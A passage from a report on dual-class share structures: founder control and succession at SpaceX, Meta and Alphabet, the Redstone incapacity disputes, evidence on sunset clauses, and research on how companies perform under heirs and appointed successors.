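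Estate tax would probably leave the family in control. The top US federal rate is 40%. If Musk's heirs sold two-fifths of his shares to pay it, starting with the one-vote shares, they would still own about 29% of the company and have roughly three-quarters of the votes. Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter on behalf of large American pension funds and other asset owners, objected that the extra votes would last indefinitely. It asked for a clause ending them within a fixed period, but SpaceX listed without one.

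### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta follows the one-eleventh rule. PRI, an international network of investors, reports in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* that he has 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. The formula gives him about 60%, counting ten votes for each of his shares and one for each of the other 87%. He could sell nearly a third of his holding and keep a majority of the votes.

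In December 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their shares during their lives. Selling that many would eventually have ended his control. In April 2016 the company, then called Facebook, proposed distributing two nonvoting shares for every existing share, the same device that Bebchuk and Kastiel describe. He could have sold the new shares to pay for his philanthropy and kept all his votes.

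Three directors, negotiating on behalf of the other shareholders, obtained conditions on his departure. His super-voting shares would convert into ordinary ones if he resigned voluntarily or the company dismissed him for serious misconduct. A limited exception for government service meant he could have left for public office without necessarily losing control. Facebook argued to shareholders that the existing charter let him leave the company, keep control, and pass it to his descendants, and that under the new terms the company would not stay under a founder's control after he stopped leading it.

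Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016, when Zuckerberg's own votes were enough to pass it. Some other shareholders sued in Delaware, arguing that the directors had given him something very valuable for almost nothing. Facebook dropped the plan a few days before a trial in late September 2017 at which he was due to testify. Zuckerberg said that the share price had risen so much that he could fund his giving and still keep control for twenty years or more.

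The lawsuit spared outside shareholders a change that could have let Zuckerberg control the company with a small fraction of its equity, but the departure conditions disappeared along with the nonvoting shares. According to *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc*, a law-school casebook page on H2O, the 2021 change to Meta's charter altered only the company's name. Zuckerberg can retire and keep his votes, and family members who receive his super-voting shares can vote them. Meta has warned investors for years that if he controls the company when he dies, control may go to a successor he chooses. Like SpaceX, it has not said who that would be.

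### Alphabet

Alphabet's founders accepted a much stricter rule on death when Google went public in 2004, and it carried over when Alphabet became Google's parent in 2015. When a holder of super-voting shares dies, the shares convert into ordinary ones. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* defines a founder as Larry Page or Sergey Brin, "each as a natural living person," so neither an heir nor an estate can take a founder's place. The one exception is that either founder can arrange for the other to vote his shares for nine months after his death, after which they convert. If both die together, a trustee whom they chose and the board approved can vote the shares for the same period.

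Page and Brin together have slightly more than half the votes. If each has 26% and Page dies, Brin could vote both blocks, or 52%, for up to nine months. Then Page's 26 votes in every 100 would shrink to 2.6, reducing the total to 76.6 and leaving Brin with about 34%. Alphabet would go from joint control to a single large shareholder who could be outvoted, without anyone selling a share or making a decision. After Brin's death, the company would have no controller unless somebody bought an enormous number of one-vote shares.

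The nine months give the survivor time to prepare, for example by settling who will sit on the board. The rule deals less well with decline. A founder who became incapable but lived another ten years would not count as dead under the charter, so he would keep his votes. Page and Brin can reduce that risk only through private arrangements. The rule also passes control to dispersed shareholders, whose concern for public safety is in doubt.

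| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the votes | Musk, more than 82% | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Page and Brin together, just over half |
| Sale to an outsider | Shares convert | Shares convert | Shares convert |
| Founder dies | Relatives, trusts and approved nonprofits can keep ten votes a share | Relatives and family trusts can keep ten votes a share | Shares convert, after nine months at most if the other founder votes them |
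| Founder leaves the top job | Votes unaffected | Votes unaffected | Votes unaffected |

### Sumner Redstone and the problem of incapacity

Viacom and CBS had to decide whether Sumner Redstone was still competent, a decision none of these three companies has faced with its founder. Redstone controlled both media companies through National Amusements, his family's cinema business, which had almost 80% of the votes in each. He held 80% of National Amusements in a trust, and his daughter Shari held the rest. He alone would vote the trust's shares until he died or became incapacitated, and then seven trustees would take over.

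The first legal challenge came from Manuela Herzer, a former companion of Redstone's who had no claim on the companies. In November 2015, she asked a Los Angeles court to find that Redstone had been incompetent when he removed her as the person who would make his medical decisions. Philippe Dauman, Viacom's chief executive and one of the seven future trustees, swore that Redstone had been attentive and engaged when Dauman visited him. In May 2016, the judge watched recorded testimony in which Redstone, with great difficulty, made clear that he wanted Herzer out of his life. The judge dismissed her case without deciding whether Redstone could run a company.

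Eleven days later, Redstone removed Dauman and a longtime Viacom director, George Abrams, as trustees. They sued in Massachusetts, claiming that he no longer understood what he was doing and Shari was manipulating him. Dauman was now arguing almost the opposite of what he had sworn six months earlier, and Shari, who had been estranged from her father for years, was defending his competence. Both had a great deal to gain from their positions. If Redstone was incompetent, Dauman and Abrams were still trustees and the seven trustees might already be entitled to vote his shares; otherwise, the two men's removal was valid. The parties settled in August 2016 without a ruling on his competence, and Dauman left Viacom.

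Redstone formally went on voting the trust's shares until he died in August 2020, aged 97, but in practice Shari Redstone spoke for the family. In 2018 she wanted to merge CBS with Viacom. CBS's independent directors thought the merger would be bad for the other shareholders and expected her to replace them if they refused. That May they planned to issue new voting shares to every CBS shareholder, most of whom held nonvoting stock. That would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes from almost 80% to about 17%.

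The directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop the Redstones from interfering before the board could meet. National Amusements responded by changing CBS's bylaws so that distributing the new shares would need the support of 90% of the directors. The judge refused to issue the order, partly because the court could review the family's actions afterwards. The board voted 11 to 3 for the distribution anyway, subject to the court's approval. CBS settled with the family before trial in September 2018, on the same day that its chief executive, Leslie Moonves, left after several women accused him of sexual misconduct. CBS dropped the distribution, and National Amusements kept its votes. CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019.

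CBS's charter let its directors create voting shares, which gave them a possible way to resist the controlling shareholder, though they could not be sure a court would allow it. SpaceX's board could also distribute Class A shares to everyone, but that would not affect the Class B holders' right to elect 51% of the directors and to remove them at any time. Changing that right requires a Class B vote.

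After Redstone's death, the seven trustees took over the votes, with Shari as their chair. The merged company, later renamed Paramount, struggled with the decline of cable television and the cost of streaming. In 2023 it sharply cut its dividend, which National Amusements had relied on to pay its own debts. In July 2024 the family agreed to sell National Amusements to a group led by David Ellison, the founder of the film company Skydance. The $2.4 billion deal closed in August 2025 after a federal review.

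Paramount's voting shares kept their votes whoever owned them, so the Redstones could sell control. The deal offered even the other holders of voting shares $23 a share, compared with $15 for nonvoting shares. SpaceX's heirs could not sell control this way, because their Class B shares would lose their extra votes when sold, and a sale of the whole company would bring the same price for every share. Selling would end their power without earning them a premium, so heirs who had lost interest in SpaceX would have more reason than the Redstones did to keep their shares.

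## Sunset clauses and the evidence on lasting voting control

The pension funds that objected to SpaceX's listing wanted a sunset clause, a charter rule that ends extra voting power at a set date, event or ownership level. Lawyers call extra voting power without a sunset clause, like Musk's, perpetual.

Founders have increasingly taken their companies public with more than one class of shares. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 90 operating companies that went public in the United States in 2025, and 37 of them (41%) had more than one class. Among technology companies it was 15 of 31. The average since 1980 is about 10%. Few companies listed in 2025, so a handful could change that year's percentage a lot, but dual-class companies have made up at least a fifth of listings every year since 2017. The count includes companies with and without sunset clauses.

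### Four kinds of clause

A fixed-date clause converts super-voting shares into ordinary ones on a date set in the charter, often seven or ten years after the listing. A death-or-departure clause converts them when the founder dies, becomes incapable or leaves management, depending on the charter. Alphabet's rule covers only death. An ownership clause converts them once the founder's holding falls below a threshold, such as a tenth of all shares. Under a renewal clause, the extra votes end on a set date unless the other shareholders vote to keep them.

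To see how much the choice matters, suppose the founder of the invented company holds a larger stake, 30 of the 100 shares, and that each of these carries ten votes. The founder then has 300 of the 370 votes, or 81%. The founder takes the company public at 35, sells half the stake at 47, retires as chief executive at 55 and dies at 75, leaving the remaining 15 shares to a daughter.

| Clause | Founder's age when the extra votes end | Votes the founder or daughter then has |
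|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, ten years | 45 | 30% |
| Ownership below 20% | 47 | 15% |
| Death or departure | 55 | 15% |
| Death only | 75 | 15% |
| Renewal vote every ten years | 45, or at whichever later vote the founder loses | 30% at the first vote, 15% later |
| No clause | Never | 64% |

The extra votes can therefore last ten years or forty, depending on the sunset clause. When they end, each share has one vote and control passes to whoever owns the shares that day, without anyone appointing a successor. At 45, the founder would still be the largest shareholder by far and might keep winning elections if the other investors were scattered. At 55, with 15% of the shares, the founder could lose to a few large funds acting together.

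Each clause also changes the founder's incentives. A founder who would lose control by retiring may stay too long as chief executive, and one who would lose it by selling may keep shares that would otherwise have gone to charity. Tian and his co-author, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, object to the second effect, arguing that governance rules should not punish founders for giving their money away.

Ownership clauses are routine when private equity firms take companies public. Ervine (2026) reports on a survey of such listings in which 84% of the companies let shareholders call special meetings. This right is meant for the private equity firm and typically ends once the firm's stake falls below a threshold. At 77% of the companies, charter amendments also begin to require a supermajority when the firm's voting power falls. The other shareholders' share of the votes therefore grows just as the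 charter becomes harder to change, and some of the departing controller's power passes to the directors already in office.

### How the value of extra votes changes with age

Researchers have mostly used share prices to evaluate sunset clauses. Their usual measure is Tobin's *q*, the market value of a company divided by the value of its assets. A *q* of 2 means that investors value the company at twice the value of its assets.

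Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, compared American dual-class and single-class companies from 1980 to 2019. The dual-class companies had higher average valuations when they went public, and there is some evidence that this reflects their founders' vision and leadership. The premium tends to disappear as the companies age, possibly because the founders sell shares but keep their votes, which widens the gap between their control and their ownership. In an early version of the study, which Roddel (2018) summarized for the University of Notre Dame, the premium was gone about six years after the companies went public.

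*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019; working paper, last revised August 2026) offers an explanation of why the premium comes and goes. Founders do a lot of work that is worth little outside their own company. Once the work is done, shareholders with ordinary voting rights may dismiss the founder and keep the benefit. A founder who foresees this will put in less effort. Extra votes remove the threat, so the founder works harder, but also becomes harder to restrain and starts running the company for personal ends, such as by pursuing pet projects that lose money or avoiding unpleasant decisions.

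In their model, the founder diverts a growing fraction of the company's cash, *b* = *φ*(1 − e^(−*τt*)), where *t* is the number of years, *φ* is the largest fraction the founder will ever divert and *τ* is how fast the founder becomes entrenched. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *φ* is 20% and *τ* is 0.1. The founder then diverts about 2% of the cash after one year, 10% after seven and 17% after twenty. Suppose also that the protected founder's extra effort raises cash flow by 20%, and that investors discount future payouts at a rate five percentage points above the payouts' growth. The company is then worth 4% more to outside investors at the start than it would be with one vote per share. This advantage disappears after about seven years, and in the long run the company is worth 4% less. Payouts stay higher than they would be with one vote per share until about year 18, but the share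 price falls behind earlier because investors expect the founder to divert more in later years.

Kim and colleagues then looked for this pattern among 1,151 American dual-class companies between 1971 and 2022. They compared 186 companies that adopted extra votes with companies that kept one vote per share, and 224 that gave up extra votes with companies that kept them. In the year of adoption, *q* rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. It stayed higher for about five years, then declined, and the gap had essentially closed after ten. At companies that gave up extra votes, *q* fell at first and later recovered. They used citations to the companies' patents as a proxy for the founder's effort. These citations rose after adoption and kept rising, and they fell after the extra votes ended.

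Stock-market reactions to the announcements are consistent with this. When companies that had been public for twelve years or less said they would adopt extra votes, their shares gained 2.9% on average in the surrounding week. The reaction at older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative. When companies said they would abolish extra votes, the reaction was 5.2 points higher at older companies than at young ones. Among the 114 companies whose super-voting and ordinary shares both trade, the premium for super-voting shares averaged 5.1%, and it was 9.6 points higher in the oldest quarter of companies than in the youngest. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that control becomes more valuable to whoever has it, at the other shareholders' expense.

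The third piece of evidence had the most political influence and is the thinnest. In February 2018 Robert Jackson, a new commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, used his first public speech to attack perpetual extra votes. The speech, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), gave his own views, not the agency's. According to Governance Intelligence's *SEC's Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018), he accepted that extra votes can help entrepreneurs for a limited time but said that permanent ones create "corporate royalty." His staff examined 157 dual-class listings, 71 with sunset clauses and 86 without. Seven or more years after listing, the companies without a clause traded at a discount to those with one.

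Only companies that had listed by early 2011 could have reached that age, so the key comparison uses fewer than 157. Bernard Sharfman, a corporate-law scholar writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2018), objected to Jackson's analysis and to its measure of value. A known weakness of *q* is that accounts leave out most of what a company has built through research, so a research-heavy company can have a high *q* merely because its recorded assets are small. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues checked their result against announcement returns, which do not depend on the accounts.

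### Companies choose their own structure

Share structures are not assigned at random. Investors will accept terms from the founder of a sought-after company that they would refuse from others, so a premium at the listing may only show that founders of strong companies can get extra votes. The premium may later decline because rivals catch up, as can happen to any outstanding company. Jackson's comparison has a similar problem, because founders who agreed to a sunset clause may have differed from those who refused one in ways that affect the share price years later.

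Kim and colleagues answer this best, though not completely. They follow the same companies before and after they change their structure, and in the years before the change, these companies' *q* and patents moved in parallel with those of the comparison group. They also reason that if selection alone explained the pattern, founders who chose extra votes would put in less effort than others, yet patent citations rose. But the data would look much the same if founders who privately expected five good years secured extra votes just before them.

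A former stock-exchange rule allows a test closer to an experiment. Until 1986 the New York Stock Exchange required one vote per share, while the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq let companies give some shares extra votes. As hostile takeovers spread in the early 1980s, founders on all three exchanges had reason to want protection, but those listed in New York could not use extra votes to get it. Kim and colleagues matched companies that adopted extra votes on the other two exchanges with similar companies in New York, and found that *q* was about 0.28 higher for the adopters five to eleven quarters after adoption. The test covers only 22 cases. Because it stops in September 1986, it supports the early rise in value but provides no evidence about the later decline.

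Other findings weaken the case for sunsets. Ritter tracked 9,253 listings from 1980 to 2024 for up to three years each. Buyers of dual-class technology companies earned 42.7% on average, 18.6 points more than comparable shares. Single-class technology companies returned 19.7%, 2.4 points less than comparable shares. Outside technology, both kinds trailed comparable shares, dual-class companies by slightly less. Other studies also find a premium for dual-class companies in the first three years, so Ritter's figures don't contradict the later decline. But they make it hard to claim that investors in dual-class companies get a bad deal from the start. The 42.7% average covers only 309 companies, however, so a few very large gains could have raised it.

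Kim and colleagues also found that when companies without a sunset clause gave up their extra votes, their valuations fell, but at companies with a clause the change had no visible effect. They suggest that the clauses have a drawback, because founders who know their control will expire invest less in the company from the beginning, leaving less to lose when it does. But investors had known about the clause for years, so the price may simply have reflected it already.

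### A fixed date or a renewal vote

Bebchuk and Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder with a small stake will rarely give up control voluntarily, so extra votes should lapse after a set period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend them. In the invented company, only the 70 shares not held by the founder would count at the first renewal.

The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon replied in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed number of years is arbitrary, since a founder may have lost the ability to lead after four years or be at their best after twenty-five. The evidence gives them some support. The premium disappears after about six years in one study and ten in another, Jackson used a cutoff of seven, and all of these figures are averages across very different companies.

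Sonnenfeld and Tian make a similar complaint more harshly. They mock critics who propose sunset periods of seven, ten and fifteen years without agreeing on any, and ask what shareholders would have lost if a ten-year clause had ended Warren Buffett's control of Berkshire Hathaway in 1975. They also looked at the ten dual-class companies that performed best over the past two decades. More than half had controllers who stayed beyond twenty years, and all of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them. But this proves very little, because companies whose controllers did badly in later years would not be on the list.

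A renewal vote answers much of this, because the sunset date then forces a decision instead of ending control automatically. Shareholders in a company like Berkshire could have voted to keep Buffett's control, while a failing founder would have to explain why shareholders should renew theirs. The harder objection comes from Kim and colleagues. If founders work harder because nobody can dismiss them, the possibility of losing a vote in year ten will weaken that effect in year one, even for a founder who would have won. Their evidence on companies with sunset clauses is too indirect to show by how much.

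### Whether the clauses hold when they fall due

A sunset clause is part of the charter, which shareholders can amend. Whether the founder can delay the sunset therefore depends on who can vote on the amendment.

Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, let its sunset clause take effect. Veeva (2023) reported to the SEC that all its Class B shares automatically became Class A shares on October 15, 2023, ten years after its listing. Veeva's *2023 Public Benefit Report* (2023) describes it as the first public company to convert from an ordinary Delaware corporation to a public benefit corporation, in February 2021, after its voting shareholders overwhelmingly approved the change. So a company can end extra voting rights and keep its public purpose. This was an easy case, though, because Veeva considers its purpose consistent with shareholders' long-term interests and investors gave up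 little by leaving it alone. A purpose that regularly cost investors money would be harder to keep.

By contrast, shareholders of The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company run by its founder, Jeff Green, voted in December 2020 to make December 22, 2025 the latest end date for the extra votes. The change needed two-thirds of all the votes, and The Trade Desk (2020) also required a majority of the Class A holders, so Green could not pass it with his own shares alone.

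Three months before the deadline, the company asked for another ten years. Grogan-Fenn (2025) reported in *Double Trouble* that Green owned almost 98% of the super-voting shares and had 48.4% of all the votes, and that this time he could use them without restriction. He would need only about 3% of the other votes to reach half, and about 35% to reach two-thirds. The resolution also included an unrelated waiver of jury trials in some lawsuits, so shareholders could not accept one change and reject the other. A committee of independent directors backed the extension, and according to Quartr's *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary* (2025), the board argued that it would preserve strategic flexibility and long-term leadership under Green.

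The extension passed. Boardroom Alpha's figures for the May 2026 director elections give some idea of what the ordinary shareholders thought of their position. The Class A holders, voting alone on the one director reserved for them, withheld 169.3 million votes and cast 82.8 million in favour, but she was elected anyway. Green won by 631.5 million to 51.3 million in a vote where the super-voting shares also counted. Shareholders withhold votes for many reasons, so the Class A holders may have been unhappy about more than the extension.

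In July 2025 shareholders of Wise, a British payments company, also approved a ten-year extension of its extra votes, in a package that moved its main listing to the United States. One of its co-founders had publicly urged the company to hold separate votes on the two questions. Thomas Bolger of Minerva Analytics, an adviser on shareholder voting, told Grogan-Fenn that if controllers can vote on their own extension, the clause is "a sunset provision in name only." A coalition of large investors wants extra votes either to end within seven years or to be approved separately by each class of shares at least every seven years. The Trade Desk's 2020 vote shows that requiring separate approval is workable, and its 2025 vote shows that a company can leave out the requirement the next time unless the charter makes it binding.

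### What share prices leave out

All these studies measure only what investors gain or lose, so a well-run study could find that extra votes reduced *q* at the companies where they prevented the most harm to people outside the company, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues count a lasting rise in cited patents as a benefit of protected founders, which is reasonable for most companies. But at a frontier developer, faster invention may be what worries the public. Their main samples also exclude banks and utilities, where one company's failure can do a lot of damage to everyone else.

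In their model, extra votes make more sense when little of what the founder takes is wasted, for example because the founder's preferences are partly altruistic. A founder who spends the company's money on keeping strangers safe would fit this description. But the model takes the founder's motives as given, and outsiders at an AI company cannot do that.

A renewal vote would also discourage a careful founder from holding back a profitable model before the vote, since shareholders might respond by ending the founder's control. An event clause avoids that pressure and protects founders who care about safety for as long as they are in office. But it then gives the votes to shareholders when the person who was willing to give up profit for safety has gone.

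How much power changes hands also depends on what the founder owns. If a fixed-date clause took effect at Meta today, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 61% to about 13%. Musk held 48.4% of SpaceX's shares in June, so he would still have close to half the votes with one vote per share. He would lose the separate Class B right to elect most of the board, but his control would otherwise change little until he sold his shares or died.

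When founders' votes end, power can pass to a body other than ordinary shareholders. At Anthropic, the founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain, but a trust holds a second share that elects a majority of the directors and never expires (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

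## How companies perform under heirs and appointed successors

If a founder's extra votes have no sunset clause, the founder's death leaves open who will vote the shares and who will run the company. An heir can do both, or can keep the votes and hire a chief executive. Most of the research on heirs covers those who became chief executive, and it measures success by profit or share price.

### Why a founder might pass over the better manager

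*Family Firms* (Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer, 2003) models the choice facing a founder who is ready to stop managing. It assumes that an outside professional would run the company better than the heir. The founder can give the heir the job, hire the professional and keep enough shares to have a reason to monitor the new manager, or hire the professional and sell every share on the stock market. The model also assumes that no better manager has the money to buy the company; if one did, the founder would sell it to them.

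A founder might choose a child over a professional manager for two reasons. The founder may enjoy seeing the child run the company, a pleasure that economists call amenity potential. A professional can also divert the company's money, for example through excessive pay or deals with businesses they own. The law limits how much they can take, and the founder can reduce it further by monitoring them, but monitoring is costly.

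Suppose a company would earn $100 million under a professional and $80 million under the heir. The professional could earn $10 million elsewhere, so the founder can hope for at most $90 million by hiring one. Seeing the heir in charge is worth $5 million to the founder, which makes that option worth $85 million in total. With one assumed price for monitoring, the model gives these results:

| Revenue the law lets a manager divert | Stake the founder keeps with a professional | Cost of monitoring | Value of hiring the professional | Founder's choice |
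|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | None | None | $90 million | Professional |
| 20% | 20% | $1 million | $89 million | Professional |
| 40% | 60% | $9 million | $81 million | Heir |

The founder chooses the heir over a manager when the law would let the manager divert more than about 32%. The value of choosing the heir does not depend on the law, because whatever a founding family gains by diverting money, it loses by getting less for the shares it sells.

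This helps explain why family management is more common in countries where the law protects outside investors poorly. But a founder who valued having the heir in charge at more than $10 million would appoint the heir however good the law was. Burkart and colleagues cite American media and professional sports as industries where families keep control despite strong legal protection, partly because owning such companies is exciting and brings influence.

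A frontier developer probably belongs in the same group. A founder who believes that only a trusted successor will protect the mission puts a high value on naming that person, and better protection for investors will not change the founder's mind. The model also leaves out harm to people outside the company, and it assumes, rather than proves, that heirs are worse managers.

### Heirs as chief executives

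Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, studied 335 changes of chief executive at listed American companies between 1980 and 2001. Each company had a large shareholder, a founder still in a senior position, or several members of one family among its directors, officers or shareholders. In 122 cases the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the old one, the founder or a large shareholder. These relatives were about 43 on average when they took over, eight years younger than the other successors.

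He compared the three years before each change with the three years after it. Operating profit as a percentage of assets fell by 1.9 percentage points at companies that appointed a relative and rose by 0.2 points at the others. The companies had been earning about 14% of assets, so the 2.1-point gap equaled roughly 15% of their profits. The gap was about as large after he allowed for industry trends and for the tendency of unusually good or bad results to fade.

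To see whether the relatives had earned their jobs, he looked at where they had gone to college. He found no record that 54 of them had studied for a degree at any of the 189 most selective American colleges. Profitability at their companies fell by 4.3 points on average, with declines in 40 of the 54 cases. It did not fall significantly under relatives who had attended a selective college. Among unrelated chief executives, college selectivity did not predict a decline, presumably because they had already proved themselves at work. College is a crude measure of ability, but the result suggests that relatives do badly when nobody has tested them.

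Families don't choose successors at random, though. They may appoint a relative when the business is about to slow down for other reasons, or an outsider when it is about to recover. Comparing the companies' performance before and after the change can't rule this out.

In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen, Pérez-González and colleagues (2006) dealt with the problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which affects who gets the job but should not otherwise affect the company. They used Danish official records, which link people to their parents, children and spouses, to trace the families behind 5,334 successions between 1994 and 2002. A relative took over in 39% of cases when the first child was a boy and in 29.4% when it was a girl.

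Family members took over at 39% of companies whose departing head had a first-born son and 29.4% of those whose departing head had a first-born daughter. Having a son therefore changed the outcome at about 9.6% of companies. Bennedsen and colleagues found that profitability fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points more in the first group than in the second. If a son affects profit only through the succession, the whole difference comes from that 9.6%. Using the lower figure, family succession reduced profitability at those companies by an average of 0.8 ÷ 0.096, or about 8 points.

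The researchers estimate a loss of six points or more in their main results and at least four in their summary. The average company in the study earned 6.5% on its assets, so even a four-point loss is severe. A simple comparison of family successions with the others shows a gap of only about one point, which suggests that families tend to hand over to a relative when the prospects are good. If the same is true in America, Pérez-González's figures understate the damage.

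The design would fail if a first-born son affected the company in some other way. The researchers therefore checked that the two groups of companies were similar in size, age and profitability before the succession, and that the departing heads had similar numbers of children and divorces. Profits did not diverge before the handover, and the companies that fell behind did not recover later. A separate test used the deaths of chief executives, whose timing the family could not have planned, and gave a loss of 3.7 points.

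This result may not apply to a large company. The method only covers families whose choice between a relative and an outsider depends on whether they have a son. A family with an outstanding child would probably have appointed that child anyway, so the estimate doesn't apply to the best heirs. The companies were also tiny, with average assets of about $1.4 million among those that passed to a relative. But the losses were larger at bigger companies, in fast-growing industries and in industries with highly skilled staff, and a frontier developer fits all three descriptions.

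Bennedsen and colleagues found little support for the claim, often made by defenders of family management, that heirs take a longer view. Heirs did not invest more than outsiders did, and among the less profitable companies, those run by heirs were more likely to go bankrupt or close.

Large Japanese companies were an exception in the second half of the twentieth century, when those run by heirs did better than similar companies run by professional managers. Japanese business families sometimes adopt a capable adult as their heir, which gives them more candidates and may help explain the difference. A founder who is free to leave control to anyone, as Musk is at SpaceX, could also choose a capable successor from outside the family, without adopting them.

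### Heirs who vote but do not manage

Musk's or Zuckerberg's heirs would not have to run the companies themselves. The Danish study provides some evidence on this arrangement, because in many cases a member of the departing head's family stayed on the board. At these companies, outside chief executives outperformed relatives on profits by about as much as in the full sample, so the lower profits under relatives seem to come from who manages the company.

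Villalonga and Amit (2005), in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, examined the question directly, using 508 of America's largest companies between 1994 and 2000. Their measure was Tobin's *q*, which averaged 1.95 at companies with no founding family involved. At family companies it depended on who held the two top positions:

| | Founder is chief executive | Descendant is chief executive | Hired chief executive |
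|---|---|---|---|
| Founder chairs the board | 3.12 | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| Descendant chairs the board | None | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Someone else chairs the board | None | None | 1.94 |

The figure for a founder supervising a descendant rests on only ten observations. The rest of the table suggests that investors valued founders highly, even those who had given up daily management, but did not value their children in the same way. *q* was 1.16 higher than at nonfamily companies when a founder was chief executive and 0.23 lower when a descendant was. When Villalonga and Amit controlled for other differences between the companies, the founders' advantage shrank and the descendants' shortfall grew. Hired chief executives at family companies made no difference. The whole loss came from companies under the second generation. Those under later generations were level with nonfamily companies, perhaps because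 the families that managed badly had already sold.

They also looked at families that held a larger share of the votes than of the stock, whether through super-voting shares or other means. With a founder as chief executive, *q* averaged 2.44 where the family had extra votes and 3.42 where it did not, although the gap was only weakly significant. With a descendant as chief executive, the averages were 1.75 and 1.72, so extra votes seem to have made no difference. Where the family had extra votes and a hired chief executive, *q* averaged 1.94, about the same as at nonfamily companies.

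For shareholders, an heir who votes the shares and hires a manager looks roughly neutral on average, while an heir who manages looks costly. The evidence on heirs who only vote is weaker, because nobody has tested voting control with anything like the first-born-child design. Villalonga and Amit's companies may have brought in descendants because business was bad. The descendant effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same companies over time, but they had only 21 changes to work with. In continental Europe, listed companies whose founders' descendants sat on the board without managing did better than nonfamily companies, which is at least consistent with the view that heirs who don't manage don't hurt performance.

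Several heirs may also share control. Ellul, Pagano and Panunzi (2010), in *Inheritance Law and Investment in Family Firms*, cite research finding that Thai family companies performed worse when more brothers shared control, and they note that family quarrels can paralyse decisions. SpaceX's charter lets super-voting shares pass to any number of relatives, so a divided family could come to control the company.

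### Founders whose boards replace them

Most founders of young companies lose the top job long before they die. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) followed 202 internet startups and found that success in finishing the product or raising a new round of money made a founder more likely to be replaced. Once the product is finished, the job shifts to selling and managing people, which take different skills from building. New money brings in investors, who often have the power to insist on a new chief executive.

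Control of a venture-backed startup usually passes from founders to investors gradually. Ewens and Malenko, in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, found that founders typically control the board at first. Independent directors join after the second round of financing and hold the tie-breaking vote, and investors take control at later stages.

Boards tend to dismiss founders when things are going badly, so the fact that startups that replace their founders do worse than those that don't doesn't show whether replacement helps. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, separated the effect of the dismissal from the trouble that led to it by using changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete clauses, which stop executives from leaving to join a rival. These laws affect how many experienced executives a startup can hire, and so how easily its board can replace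 a founder, but they don't depend on how well the startup is doing. They found that replacing the founder improved performance. In *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup*, which compared closely matched companies, the gains were larger when the new chief executive came from outside, and larger again if that person had run a startup before.

This is good evidence that replacing a founder can be worthwhile, though only by investors' standards. Ewens and Marx cite a sample of more than 22,000 venture-funded startups in which 75% ended up worth nothing and 0.39% were worth $500 million or more. Investors who depend on those few successes want a chief executive who will aim for one. At a frontier developer, the same pressure could remove a founder for being careful, and investors' standards would still rate the company as better run.

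Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found that boards were more likely to keep a founder as chief executive when the senior team held specialized technical knowledge. Most frontier AI developers have such a team, unlike the typical startup, so the gains from replacing founders elsewhere may not apply to them. At SpaceX and Meta, the founders control the boards, so the boards can't replace them against their will.

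Even a successful replacement can lead a company to abandon its purpose. Haveman and Khaire (2004) describe earlier research showing that organizations often change strategy after their founders leave, partly because the successor usually comes from outside. The experienced outsider who does most for profits is therefore also likely to change the company's direction. Whether that change is good depends on the old direction, which studies of startup performance don't try to judge.

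### What happens when someone dies suddenly

Sudden deaths come closest to a fair test of what a person was worth to a company, because nobody chose the timing. Pérez-González's sample includes 12 unexpected deaths of chief executives who belonged to the founding family or held a large stake. Within days, the companies' share prices rose on average 6.6% more than market movements would predict, with gains in 10 of the 12 cases. The average gain was 3.8% when a relative took over and 9.4% when an outsider did, but with only six companies in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

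Earlier studies had found the same pattern. Pérez-González summarizes a 1985 study by Bruce Johnson and his co-authors, in which share prices rose after founders who were chief executives died suddenly. In 1993 Myron Slovin and Marie Sushka found that prices rose when a chief executive with a concentrated stake died, and that being the founder made no significant difference. Contests for control also became more common after such deaths, so investors may have been hoping for a takeover bid as much as for a better manager.

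That hope depends on the votes becoming available. At Alphabet, they would become available no later than nine months after the second founder's death. At SpaceX and Meta, the heirs could keep the extra votes and no bidder could win without their support, so investors would have less reason for optimism.

Studies of share prices cover only listed companies, which are usually old enough to have a second layer of managers. Young private companies may fare much worse under a successor. The economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide followed new Norwegian companies after their founders died and found large, lasting falls in sales. Those companies were small, and a frontier developer with thousands of staff should cope better, but it may still depend on one person to raise money or hold a research team together.

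Supervisors can be hard to replace too. Ewens and Sosyura (2023), in *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, studied startups after a venture capitalist on their board died. These startups were more likely to fail, less likely to go public, and raised money from a narrower set of investors, even after a replacement joined the board. Recruitment did not suffer, so the dead director's main contribution was probably financial judgement and contacts. A founder who plans for trustees to choose one another over decades is assuming that trustees are easier to replace than these directors were.

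### Pollution and research spending

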